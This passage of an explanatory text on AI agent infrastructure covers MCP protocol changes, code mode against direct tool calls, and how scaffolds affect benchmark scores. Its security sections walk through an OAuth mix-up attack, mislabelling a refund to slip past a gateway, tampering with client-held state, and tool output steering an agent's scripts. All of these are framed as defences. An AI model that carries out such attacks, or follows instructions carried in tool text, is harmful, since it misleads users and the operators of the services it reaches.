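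 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "ORD-1042", "amount": 20,
                          "reason": "damaged"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

Suppose the shop runs three copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. In the old arrangement, if the first copy opened the session and the load balancer sent the refund request to the second, the second had no record of the session ID. The shop had to either send all of a client's requests to the same copy or give the three copies a shared store of sessions. In the new arrangement, any copy can handle any request, so the shop can add a fourth when traffic rises and remove it afterwards. The drawback is that every request repeats some metadata,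 but this uses no tokens because the metadata travels between client and server and doesn't enter the model's context window.

The new header lines repeat the method and the tool's name outside the message body, so a gateway in front of the server can count, route or block calls to `issue_refund` without reading the body. Servers reject a request if the headers and the body don't match. Without this check, an attacker could label a refund as a harmless order lookup and get it past the gateway.

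A client can send a `server/discover` request to get a server's abilities and supported versions in advance, but it doesn't have to. If the client uses a version the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it accepts, and the client can try again.

The new version also removes a way to resume a response after the connection breaks. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must now send the request again under a new ID. Repeating an order lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund request could pay the customer twice if the connection broke after the shop had paid the 20 euros and before the confirmation arrived. The shop's server has to guard against this itself, for instance by refusing a second refund with the same reference number.

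### State that the model can see

Many services still need to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The specification recommends doing this with handles, which are identifiers that the server creates and returns as part of a tool's result. For example, the model calls `create_basket` and receives text such as "Created basket bsk_a1b2c3". When it later calls `add_item`, it includes `bsk_a1b2c3` as an argument, and the server looks up the basket by that identifier. MCP handles this identifier as ordinary text.

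In a post on the May 2026 release candidate (a trial version), the Model Context Protocol's maintainers argue that handles are often more powerful than sessions, because the model can see them, reason about them and pass them from one tool to another. For example, an agent could fill two baskets and compare their prices. The maintainers base this on their experience and give no measurements. Handles also require the model to copy the identifier correctly, a job that software used to do, and in a long task compaction could remove the identifier from the history.

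If users log in, a handle alone should not give access to a basket, and the server should check on every call that the user may open it. If users don't log in, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be long, random and valid only for a limited time. The specification also suggests stating the expiry rule in the tool's description, where the model can read it before creating a basket.

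### Questions during a call

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish. In earlier versions it sent the question over a connection that had to stay open. Now it returns an incomplete result. If the shop wants the user to confirm refunds, the answer to the refund call might be:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
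      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund 20 euros for order ORD-1042?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"approve": {"type": "boolean"}}
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJvcmRlciI6Ik9SRC0xMDQyIn0"
  }
}
```

The host shows the server's question to the user. The client then repeats the original call under a new ID, adding the user's answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`, which contains whatever the server needs to continue. Any copy of the server can therefore handle the second request. A server may ask a question only while it is working on a request from the client. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the feature to confirm the cost of a new project and to check with the user before running a query that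 would delete data.

The client holds `requestState` between the two requests and could alter it. Its value in the example above is encoded but not encrypted, and decodes to `{"order":"ORD-1042"}`. A server that relies on this field for anything valuable therefore needs to sign it or check it against its own records.

### Long tasks and user interfaces

Extensions are optional additions to the core protocol, with their own maintainers and version numbers. A client and a server use an extension only if both support it.

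The Tasks extension is for work that takes longer than a normal call. If a user asks for a report on a year of orders, the server can answer at once with a handle for the task. The client then checks on the task's progress with `tasks/get`, supplies further input with `tasks/update` or stops it with `tasks/cancel`. The server determines which calls become tasks. An experimental version was part of the core protocol in November 2025, and developers who built on it have to adapt their software. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that Tasks and questions to the user were generally available in Claude.

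MCP Apps, the first official extension, lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays in the conversation. The shop could show a form listing the items in an order, and the customer could tick the broken lamp. The host can inspect the page's template before running the page in a restricted frame. Actions on the page go through the same permission and logging steps as the model's tool calls.

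A newer extension, Skills over MCP, is in public beta in Claude. It lets a server publish instructions for longer jobs, such as setting up an online shop, alongside its tools. The model loads these instructions only when a task requires them, so they take up little of the context window until then.

### Authorisation, traces and retired features

An AI application may hold logins for dozens of services, some of them untrustworthy, which makes it vulnerable to a "mix-up" attack. The user starts to log in to a malicious service, which redirects the browser to the login page of a legitimate one. The legitimate service issues a one-time code, but the application is still set to complete the login with the malicious service and sends the code there. The attacker can then try to exchange the code for access to the user's account. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, login servers should attach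 their identity to the code, and the application must check that identity against the service it expected before sending the code anywhere. The protection has a gap because servers are not required to attach their identity, and the application may proceed if it is missing. The maintainers plan to close this gap in a later version.

Applications must also keep the credentials from each login server separate. Another extension lets a company's administrator approve a server once for the whole organisation, so employees don't each have to authorise it.

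The specification now standardizes the names of trace identifiers, which developers use to follow one operation through several programs. The host can put a `traceparent` value in a request's `_meta` field, and the server can pass it on to the payment system. If a refund takes a minute, a developer can then see the host's request, the server's work and the payment in one record and find the slow step. The identifiers are optional, and several tools used them before the names were standard.

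Three older features are on their way out:

- Roots told a server which folders the user was working in. Developers should now pass folders as tool arguments or in the server's settings.
- Sampling let a server request text from the host's model. Servers should now call a model provider directly, which means that the server's operator needs an account and pays for the tokens.
- Logging sent a server's diagnostic messages to the client. Local servers should now write them to the standard error channel, and others can use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

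All three still work. A new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so none of them can be removed before late July 2027.

### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP delivers tool definitions to the host, which controls how they are used. A host that loads every definition into the context window can use far more tokens for the same server than one that uses tool search. MCP doesn't make a vague tool description clearer, and the model can still pick the wrong tool or invent an order number. An agent with a shell can also reach many of the same services through ordinary command-line programs.

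MCP does not establish that a server is trustworthy. Clients and servers state their own names and versions, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that these are "not verified by the protocol". Encryption and OAuth can help confirm which service a client has reached, but not whether its tools work as described. A server can also attach annotations to a tool, such as marking it read-only. Under the specification, clients are not to trust these annotations unless they come from a trusted server, since a tool marked read-only could still delete files. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call, so a host that runs every call without asking still conforms.

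MCP does not isolate the code that a server runs. A local server is a program on the user's machine, and unless someone restricts it, it can typically read the user's files and open network connections. A filesystem tool meant to work in one folder stays there only if its own code, the operating system or a sandbox enforces the limit. The frame around an MCP App restricts only the page that the user sees, and the server behind it runs with whatever access its operator has given it.

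## What does a model gain from writing and running code?

Suppose the shop wants to know how much it refunded last month on orders that arrived late. It had 1,200 orders. An agent that can only look up orders has to request them in batches, read every record and add up the refunds itself. If the scaffold also offers a tool that runs programs, the model can write a short script that fetches the orders, picks out the late ones and prints the total refunded. The model sends the script to the scaffold as the argument of an ordinary tool call, then reads one number instead of 1,200 records.

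### Exact results, error messages, files and loops

A program does arithmetic exactly. A model that adds up a long column of figures has to predict the digits of the total, and it can skip or miscopy an entry. If it handles each of 1,200 amounts correctly with probability 0.999, it gets all of them right only about 30% of the time (0.999^1200). Python avoids these errors, but it carries out a wrong formula just as exactly, as when the discount function subtracted 10 instead of 10%.

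Running code also produces feedback. If a script tries to read a field that doesn't exist, Python stops and prints the line and the type of error, which the model can use to correct the script. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to order an iPad through a company's service catalogue using only a terminal. Its request failed because of misplaced quotation marks, and it tried web addresses that didn't exist. The agent then wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and placed the order. But code can run without errors and still give the wrong result, for example by adding up the wrong month's refunds, so the agent still needs a test or some other check.

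Files give the agent storage outside the context window. A script can save all 1,200 orders to disk and print only the count, and a later script can read them from the file. Compaction doesn't affect the file, but if the summary doesn't mention it, the model may not look for it. In a November 2025 post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic describes how an agent can save intermediate results to files so that it can resume interrupted work, and save a working script as a function for later tasks.

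Finally, a script can repeat steps and choose between them without another model call. Anthropic describes an agent waiting for a Slack message that announces the end of a software deployment. With direct calls, the agent alternates between checking the channel and pausing, and the model reprocesses the history after every check. A script can check every few seconds and return once the message appears. A script can also skip every order that arrived on time without a model call for each one.

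### CodeAct

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents express all their actions as Python code. In their method, CodeAct, the model writes Python at each turn, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output or the error. The code can call the tools the developer provides, store results in variables, and use existing Python packages, for instance to draw a chart.

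The experiments compared Python, JSON and a fixed text format as ways for 17 models to call tools. When each action could contain only one tool call, most models did about as well or better with Python. The differences were larger on 82 tasks, in areas such as travel planning and finance, that typically required several calls to several tools. On these tasks, Python had the highest or joint highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74.4% of them with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with Python, an average of 5.5 compared with more than 7.5 for each of the other formats.

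The paper offers two explanations for code's advantage: models have seen a lot of code in training, and code can combine several operations in one action. In the single-call test, where code can't combine operations, most of its advantage disappeared for the stronger models, so combining operations probably matters more than familiarity with code. Weak models gained little in absolute terms, and none of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the 82 tasks in any format.

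### Code mode, step by step

Varda and Pai applied the idea to MCP in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the internet company Cloudflare. Their software converts the tool definitions from each connected MCP server into functions in the programming language TypeScript. The model receives descriptions of these functions and a single tool that runs code. The code runs in a sandbox, where it can call the functions but has no other access to the internet, and the model receives only what the code prints.

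Varda and Pai argued that models are better at writing code than tool calls because their training data contain millions of real programs but few tool calls, most of them artificial. This argument has weakened as developers have trained models on tool use at much larger scale. They also noted that code can pass results from one tool to the next without sending them through the model, an advantage that doesn't depend on training. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (March 2026) announced that code mode was on by default in the company's portals, which give agents access to several MCP servers through one address.

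Anthropic calls the same arrangement programmatic tool calling. The post that introduced it uses the example of a manager who asks which engineering team members exceeded their third-quarter travel budget. The agent has one tool that lists the members of a department, one that returns a person's expenses and one that returns the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people, with 50 to 100 expense lines each.

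With direct calls, more than 2,000 expense lines enter the context window, and the model has to add them up person by person. At roughly 25 tokens per line, 2,000 lines come to 50,000 tokens. If the model requests the expenses one person at a time, it also rereads all the earlier results at every call, for a total of about 525,000 tokens over 21 calls. Requesting all 20 sets at once avoids the rereading, but the model still has to do the sums.

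Code mode works as follows:

1. The developer marks the three tools as callable from code, and Anthropic's software turns their definitions into Python functions.
2. The model writes a script and submits it in a single call to the code tool.
3. The script runs in a sandbox. When it reaches a function such as `get_expenses`, it pauses while the developer's application fetches the data. The data go to the script, which then continues.
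4. When the script ends, the model receives whatever the script printed.

A simplified script for this task could look like this:

```
over_budget = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    spent = 0
    for line in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"):
        spent += line["amount"]
    if spent > limit:
        over_budget.append([person["name"], spent, limit])
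print(over_budget)
```

The output lists the two or three people over budget, with their spending and limits. Anthropic's own script is faster because it looks up each job level's budget only once and fetches the expenses in parallel. Anthropic estimates that the data reaching the model falls from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

The drawback is that the model can't notice anything in the expense lines that the script doesn't look for. If one engineer booked flights for the whole team, the script lists that person as over budget and prints nothing to explain why. But keeping data away from the model can be useful in itself. For example, a script can copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model reading them.

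### How much code mode saves

In an example from Anthropic's post on code execution, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. Using code instead of direct tool calls cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7%. With direct calls, the scaffold loads the definitions of all connected tools, and the model reads the transcript and writes it out again as an argument. With code, the agent opens only the definitions it needs, and the script passes the transcript to Salesforce. This is a single example with a large set of tools and a long document, so it is weak evidence about the average task. Much of the reduction also comes from loading fewer definitions, which tool search can do without code.

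Anthropic's internal test on complex research tasks is a better guide to ordinary use. Average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic also reports that accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a knowledge retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. It doesn't say how many tasks these tests contained, so gains of this size could be partly due to chance.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, November 2026), an independent study, found larger savings. Rai built a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools for jobs such as billing, chat and stock control. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each attempted 119 task instances. Rai kept these instances sealed during development and fixed the analysis plan before running them. After each run, a program checked the company's records to determine whether the model had succeeded.

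| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, direct calls | 26,602 | 16,779 | 74,608 |
| Tokens per task, code mode | 4,362 | 5,112 | 7,553 |
| Success, direct calls | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Success, code mode | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Success, code mode without return formats | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |

Code mode reduced token use by 84% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma and 90% for Nemotron. The success rate rose by 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The 119 instances come from only 21 templates, so they are not fully independent. When Rai accounted for this, Qwen and Nemotron still did better with code mode on a combined measure of success, tokens and time.

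These comparisons mix two changes, because the agents in code mode also searched for tools instead of loading all 42 definitions. Another part of the experiment comes closer to separating them. A small model chose a few tools in advance, and the agent either called them directly or wrote scripts that used them. Writing scripts took 62% fewer tokens than direct calls for Qwen and Gemma, and 72% fewer for Nemotron. Code therefore greatly reduces token use even when the list of tools is already short, at least on tasks like these, many of which involve searching logs or adding up invoices.

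The last row of the table shows how much the scripts depended on descriptions of what each tool returns. In the travel example, the script uses the field `amount` before the model has seen any expense data. If the field is called `total_eur` instead, the script fails. A model that calls tools directly can read the first result and adapt. Rai had briefly described each tool's output, including details such as whether it was a list and which fields it contained. Without these descriptions, success fell by 23 points for Gemma and 40 for Nemotron, and both did much worse than with direct calls. Qwen lost less than two points. The agents could run up to three scripts per task, so they had some chance to inspect a result and try again, but this wasn't enough for the two weaker models.

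MCP lets a server declare the format of a tool's output, but not every server does. Rai did not test whether these declarations help as much as handwritten descriptions. The simulated tools also returned results instantly, and the tasks followed fixed patterns, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real services.

An earlier study, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), also found that code mode was more efficient. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks with ten real MCP servers. Code mode consistently used fewer tokens and less time than direct calls, and the token savings grew when a task involved two or three servers. Direct calls often took dozens of turns where code mode took one or two. In most settings, language-model judges rated the quality of the results about equally. Code mode did worse on some three-server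 tasks, typically because the script left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have caught.

Code mode also gives attackers more opportunities. Text from a tool can end up inside a running program, and an error message can influence the next script the model writes. Felendler and colleagues identify 16 classes of attack on such systems.

### Does code make tool calls more accurate?

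*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for function calling. The tools just returned their arguments, so the score depended only on whether the model called the right functions with the right values.

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The largest gain was 10.6 points, for two versions of GPT-5.6, while the five Claude models gained between 0 and 6.5 points. But across all 14 models, code averaged 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost between 20 and 27 points each. In longer scripts, these three models wrote a backslash and the letter n where Python needed an actual line break, so the scripts failed. The experiment ended after one script, so the models couldn't read the error and try again.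 In a normal agent loop, they might have recovered some of these losses.

Code had a clearer advantage when a task required many calls. On chains of at least 12 calls, it was up to 18.8 points more accurate, although the benchmark contained few chains that long. Across all 52 chained tasks, which ranged from 2 to 20 calls, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one did equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 5 could reliably write up to 70 independent JSON calls in one response, but it began to omit some at 72 and completed none of the tasks that required 100. With a script, it handled 100 without omitting any. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in either format, so not every model has this limit.

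Because the tools returned no new information, the benchmark could not measure the benefit of filtering large results. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. For example, an agent might have to get the complete list of a user's favourite songs, find every unavailable one and change the user's data accordingly. Without code, the best of 11 models succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, but no model succeeded in all three attempts on as many as 60% of the tasks. Letting the agents run code improved accuracy, but every model still succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than 70% of the tasks. A script makes counting and filtering reliable, but the model still has to work out which records the request covers and what to do with them.

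### Coding agents with only a shell or one code tool

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run programs through a shell. They also have special tools for jobs like editing files, and each of these adds a definition to the context window. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, July 2026) tested whether the agents need these extra tools.

The study tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools. The first was the agent's default set. The second kept the shell and the tools for viewing and searching files but removed the editing tools. The third was a single tool that ran Python and shell commands and kept its variables between calls. The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, and on 100 repairs to existing software from SWE-bench, with three runs per task. The table compares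 the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the default set for repairs.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
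| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

Restricting the agent to one code tool clearly saved money in two cases, computation with Claude Code and software repair with Codex. Pass rates changed by less than three points in every comparison, and none of these changes was statistically significant. All three tool sets let the agent run code, so the experiment measures the value of the other tools, not of code execution.

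The savings on repairs with Codex came from combining operations and limiting output. With the code tool, Codex made 17 tool calls per run instead of 23, while the number of model calls stayed about the same. Its scripts also cut long outputs before they reached the model. With the default tools, the longest outputs ran to about 40,000 characters, such as when a broad search matched a large data file.

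When Claude Code made repairs without its editing tool, it had to write a script for every change to a file, and it produced 40% more output tokens. The increase tended to be larger on tasks with more editing. Much of the extra cost came from tasks that the agent failed anyway. On the 49 tasks that it usually solved with each set of tools, the code tool cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

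For computation, the shell set cost less than the default tools but more than the single code tool. For repairs with Codex, it cost the most of the three, 4.8% more than the default, so removing tools doesn't save money by itself. In all the Codex tests, the researchers could only instruct Codex to avoid its editing tool, not switch it off, though it used the tool in less than 1% of cases.

Models used to benefit more from purpose-built tools. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more SWE-bench tasks with file tools designed for it than with a plain shell. The gap has probably closed because newer models are much better at using the shell.

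A shell also lets a model call functions that nobody has written a tool for. Bechard and colleagues gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, using four models. Agents with a terminal, which sent requests directly to the platforms' own interfaces, completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, while agents with off-the-shelf MCP servers completed 33% to 39%. Bechard and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to missing tools, not to MCP itself. In the iPad example, the MCP agent found the product but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket. Code mode would not have solved this, because its scripts can call only the functions that the scaffold provides. The MCP agents did best on the platform with just seven tools, which could create, read, change and delete any type of record, so the number of tools mattered less than how general they were.

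### When direct calls are better

Direct calls are simpler for a single short operation. Refunding one broken lamp takes one JSON call, and putting that call in a script only adds ways for it to fail. Anthropic advises against code mode for single calls and for quick lookups with small results. Code mode also needs longer instructions and a secure place to run the scripts. In tests by Patel and colleagues, it used more tokens than JSON until a task required about 26 independent calls. At 48 calls, it used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. The tools in those tests returned almost nothing, so code mode will start saving tokens after far fewer calls when results are large, as in the travel example.

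Direct calls also work better when the model has to read the results and judge them. Suppose the shop wants to know which customers have reported a safety problem. A script can search their messages for "fire" or "smoke", but it will miss "the plug got so hot I had to pull it out". Felendler and colleagues found that direct calls sometimes did better on tasks with a lot of open-ended text, such as those using Wikipedia and Reddit. *HyperTool* (2026), which trains models to group tool calls into blocks of code, likewise recommends such blocks mainly for retrieval, filtering, computation and aggregation. A model can combine the two approaches by using a script to narrow 5,000 messages to the 200 about lamps, then reading those itself.

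Scripts also need protection against paying the same refund twice, as MCP servers do when a client resends a request. If a script crashes after 60 of 100 refunds, the model may fix the error and rerun the script from the start. With direct calls, each completed refund appears in the model's history, but a script needs to keep its own record, for instance by writing each completed refund to a file and checking that file before paying the next one.

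## How much does changing the scaffold change a model's score?

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect directly by running the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. Across many such comparisons, the difference in pass rate has ranged from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Large gaps mostly appear when one scaffold is basic or poorly connected to the benchmark, or when a particular model and scaffold work badly together. Mature coding agents usually score within a few points of each other on software repairs. Costs can differ severalfold even when pass rates don't, and changing the scaffold can also change which model scores best.

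### Gaps of 20 points and more

Some of the largest gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including 50 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. Each model attempted these tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for software repair, and in the team's own generalist scaffold. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The leaderboard's page for these tasks, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, also covers newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34% in the other, and GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%.

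These gaps are between a scaffold made for the job and one particular general-purpose design, so they don't show how much two good products would differ. Some pairings of model and scaffold also look broken. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the tasks in one scaffold and none in the other, and cost more than $480 in each.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before acting on it. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting any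 data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

That figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect. Starace's primary analysis counts those runs as failures, which gives a gap of 14 points. The defect mostly hit the two planning scaffolds, so this method understates their advantage. Leaving the runs out can also mislead if the defect struck more often on some kinds of question than others. In the primary analysis, the gaps on the harder questions ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ReAct loop also had different tools, including a web browser where the others had a search tool, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The gap is also the best of three scores minus the worst, so it would nearly always be above zero even if the scaffolds were equally good.

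*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in six scaffolds on 106 software, data and office tasks. Averaged over the models, the NanoBot scaffold scored 76.2 and OpenClaw scored 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each score is a mark for completing the task multiplied by a mark for the quality of the process, so it is not a pass rate. Another language model awarded the process mark, and a security violation set the whole score to zero. On completion alone, the gap was 21.6 points. Each scaffold's average covers 848 runs, so chance explains little of the gap.

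Public leaderboards show gaps of similar size. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for one model on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. But different teams submit these results, so more than the scaffold may differ between them.

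### How much a score changes by chance

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, and one different choice early in a task can lead the agent to a different file and a different fix. A rerun therefore rarely gives the same score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment that reran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores of a single setup were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. A study that runs each scaffold once and finds a 3-point gap can't distinguish a scaffold effect from this variation.

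Comparing the scaffolds task by task removes some of the noise. Every agent passes the easiest tasks and fails the impossible ones, so neither kind helps to separate two scaffolds. Only the tasks on which they disagree do. If b tasks pass only in scaffold A, c tasks pass only in scaffold B and there are n tasks in total, the difference in pass rate is

(b − c)/n.

If the scaffolds are equally good, each of the b + c disagreements is as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

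With few tasks, even a lopsided split between two scaffolds isn't very surprising. In Liu and Han's reruns on 45 hard tasks, about 13% of outcomes, or 6 tasks, typically changed. If two scaffolds disagree on six tasks and all six favour the same one, their scores differ by 13 points. The probability of such a one-sided split by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3%, just under the usual significance threshold of 5%. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 22%. With only five disagreements, the probability that all five favour the same scaffold by chance is 6%, which is above the threshold.

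Suppose one scaffold really is 13 points better, and every disagreement goes its way. The number of disagreements still varies from one experiment to the next. If each of the 45 tasks has a 13% chance of producing one, about 57% of experiments will have at least six. This is why 45 tasks reveal a real difference of 12 or 13 points only about half the time.

Adding tasks reduces the chance error in the difference between two runs, but slowly. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is roughly √(f/n), where f is the share of tasks on which the runs disagree and n is the number of tasks. With f = 0.13, it is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. A study will detect a difference four times in five if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 5 points with 445 tasks. HAL's largest gaps are well above this threshold. Even if two scaffolds disagreed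 on half of its 50 tasks, the standard error would be 10 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gap would be 3.4 standard errors.

### Small gaps between coding agents

Liu and Han compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between reruns of the same setup. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and repeated runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each scaffold had the highest pass rate on two models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds' pass rates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%.

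They also checked whether a scaffold reliably wins certain tasks. For two models, they ran a pair of scaffolds twice and looked at the tasks that exactly one scaffold solved each time. On five of these tasks the same scaffold succeeded in both runs, and on seven the successful scaffold changed, which is about the split that chance would produce.

Finding no difference on 45 tasks is weak evidence that there is none. Four of the models also attempted 445 other, mostly easier tasks, which provide better evidence. For each difference between two scaffolds, Liu and Han calculated a 90% interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Eight of the twelve intervals lay entirely within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely in those cases. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2). The two scaffolds are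 very different. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

A single run on the same tasks can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

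There were two notable exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks, a gap too large to be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. Luck probably inflated that lead, since it is the largest gap in 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. Pi is another open-source coding agent.

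| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task, which leaves little room for the scaffold to make a difference. Inkling solves fewer, and its scores differ by up to 7.5 points between scaffolds. Of the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

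*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source agents (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks, using two models. The agents' pass rates differed by 2 points with one model and 8 with the other. Each combination of agent and model ran only once, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no effect to a moderate one.

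### What a share of variance means

Dan and colleagues also found that the task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Anyone who concludes from the 0.3% alone that scaffolds hardly matter would have to conclude the same about models from their 2.7%.

A share of variance is easier to judge when converted into points. A pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). The nine pass rates in the table average 93.9%, which gives a variance of 0.939 × 0.061 = 0.057. The three scaffolds average 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%. The variance of these averages is about 0.00016, so in this study a three-point range between scaffolds corresponds to 0.3% of the variance. By the same method, HAL's 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would explain only 12% of the variance (0.17² divided by 0.51 × 0.49), because the result of a single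 attempt depends mostly on luck and on which task the agent gets.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found much larger shares in *MedicalHarness* because they analysed average scores instead of single attempts. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaging over the tasks removes the differences between tasks and much of the random variation. The model explained 58% of the remaining variance, the scaffold 12%, the pairing of model and scaffold another 12%, and reruns 18%.

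The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the scaffold's shares of 0.3% and 12%. Without the task and the unexplained variation, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation in Dan and colleagues' figures, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of the two for 11%. Without the variation between reruns, the corresponding shares in the medical study are 71%, 15% and 15%.

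### Why the results differ

The same model can score very differently in different mature agents. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them in OpenHands, 31 in Claude Code and 19 in Pi. Each result comes from one scored run, but the 17-task gap between OpenHands and Pi is too large for chance. It equals 27 percentage points, and the standard error would be 8 points if the two runs disagreed on 40% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved between 31 and 38 tasks depending on the agent, a difference that could be chance. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score stayed within one point across four scaffolds.

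This table compares the designs. The last column gives the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Study | Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, with later additions | Repair specialist, generalist baseline | 50 software repairs | Mostly 1 | 6 to 48 |
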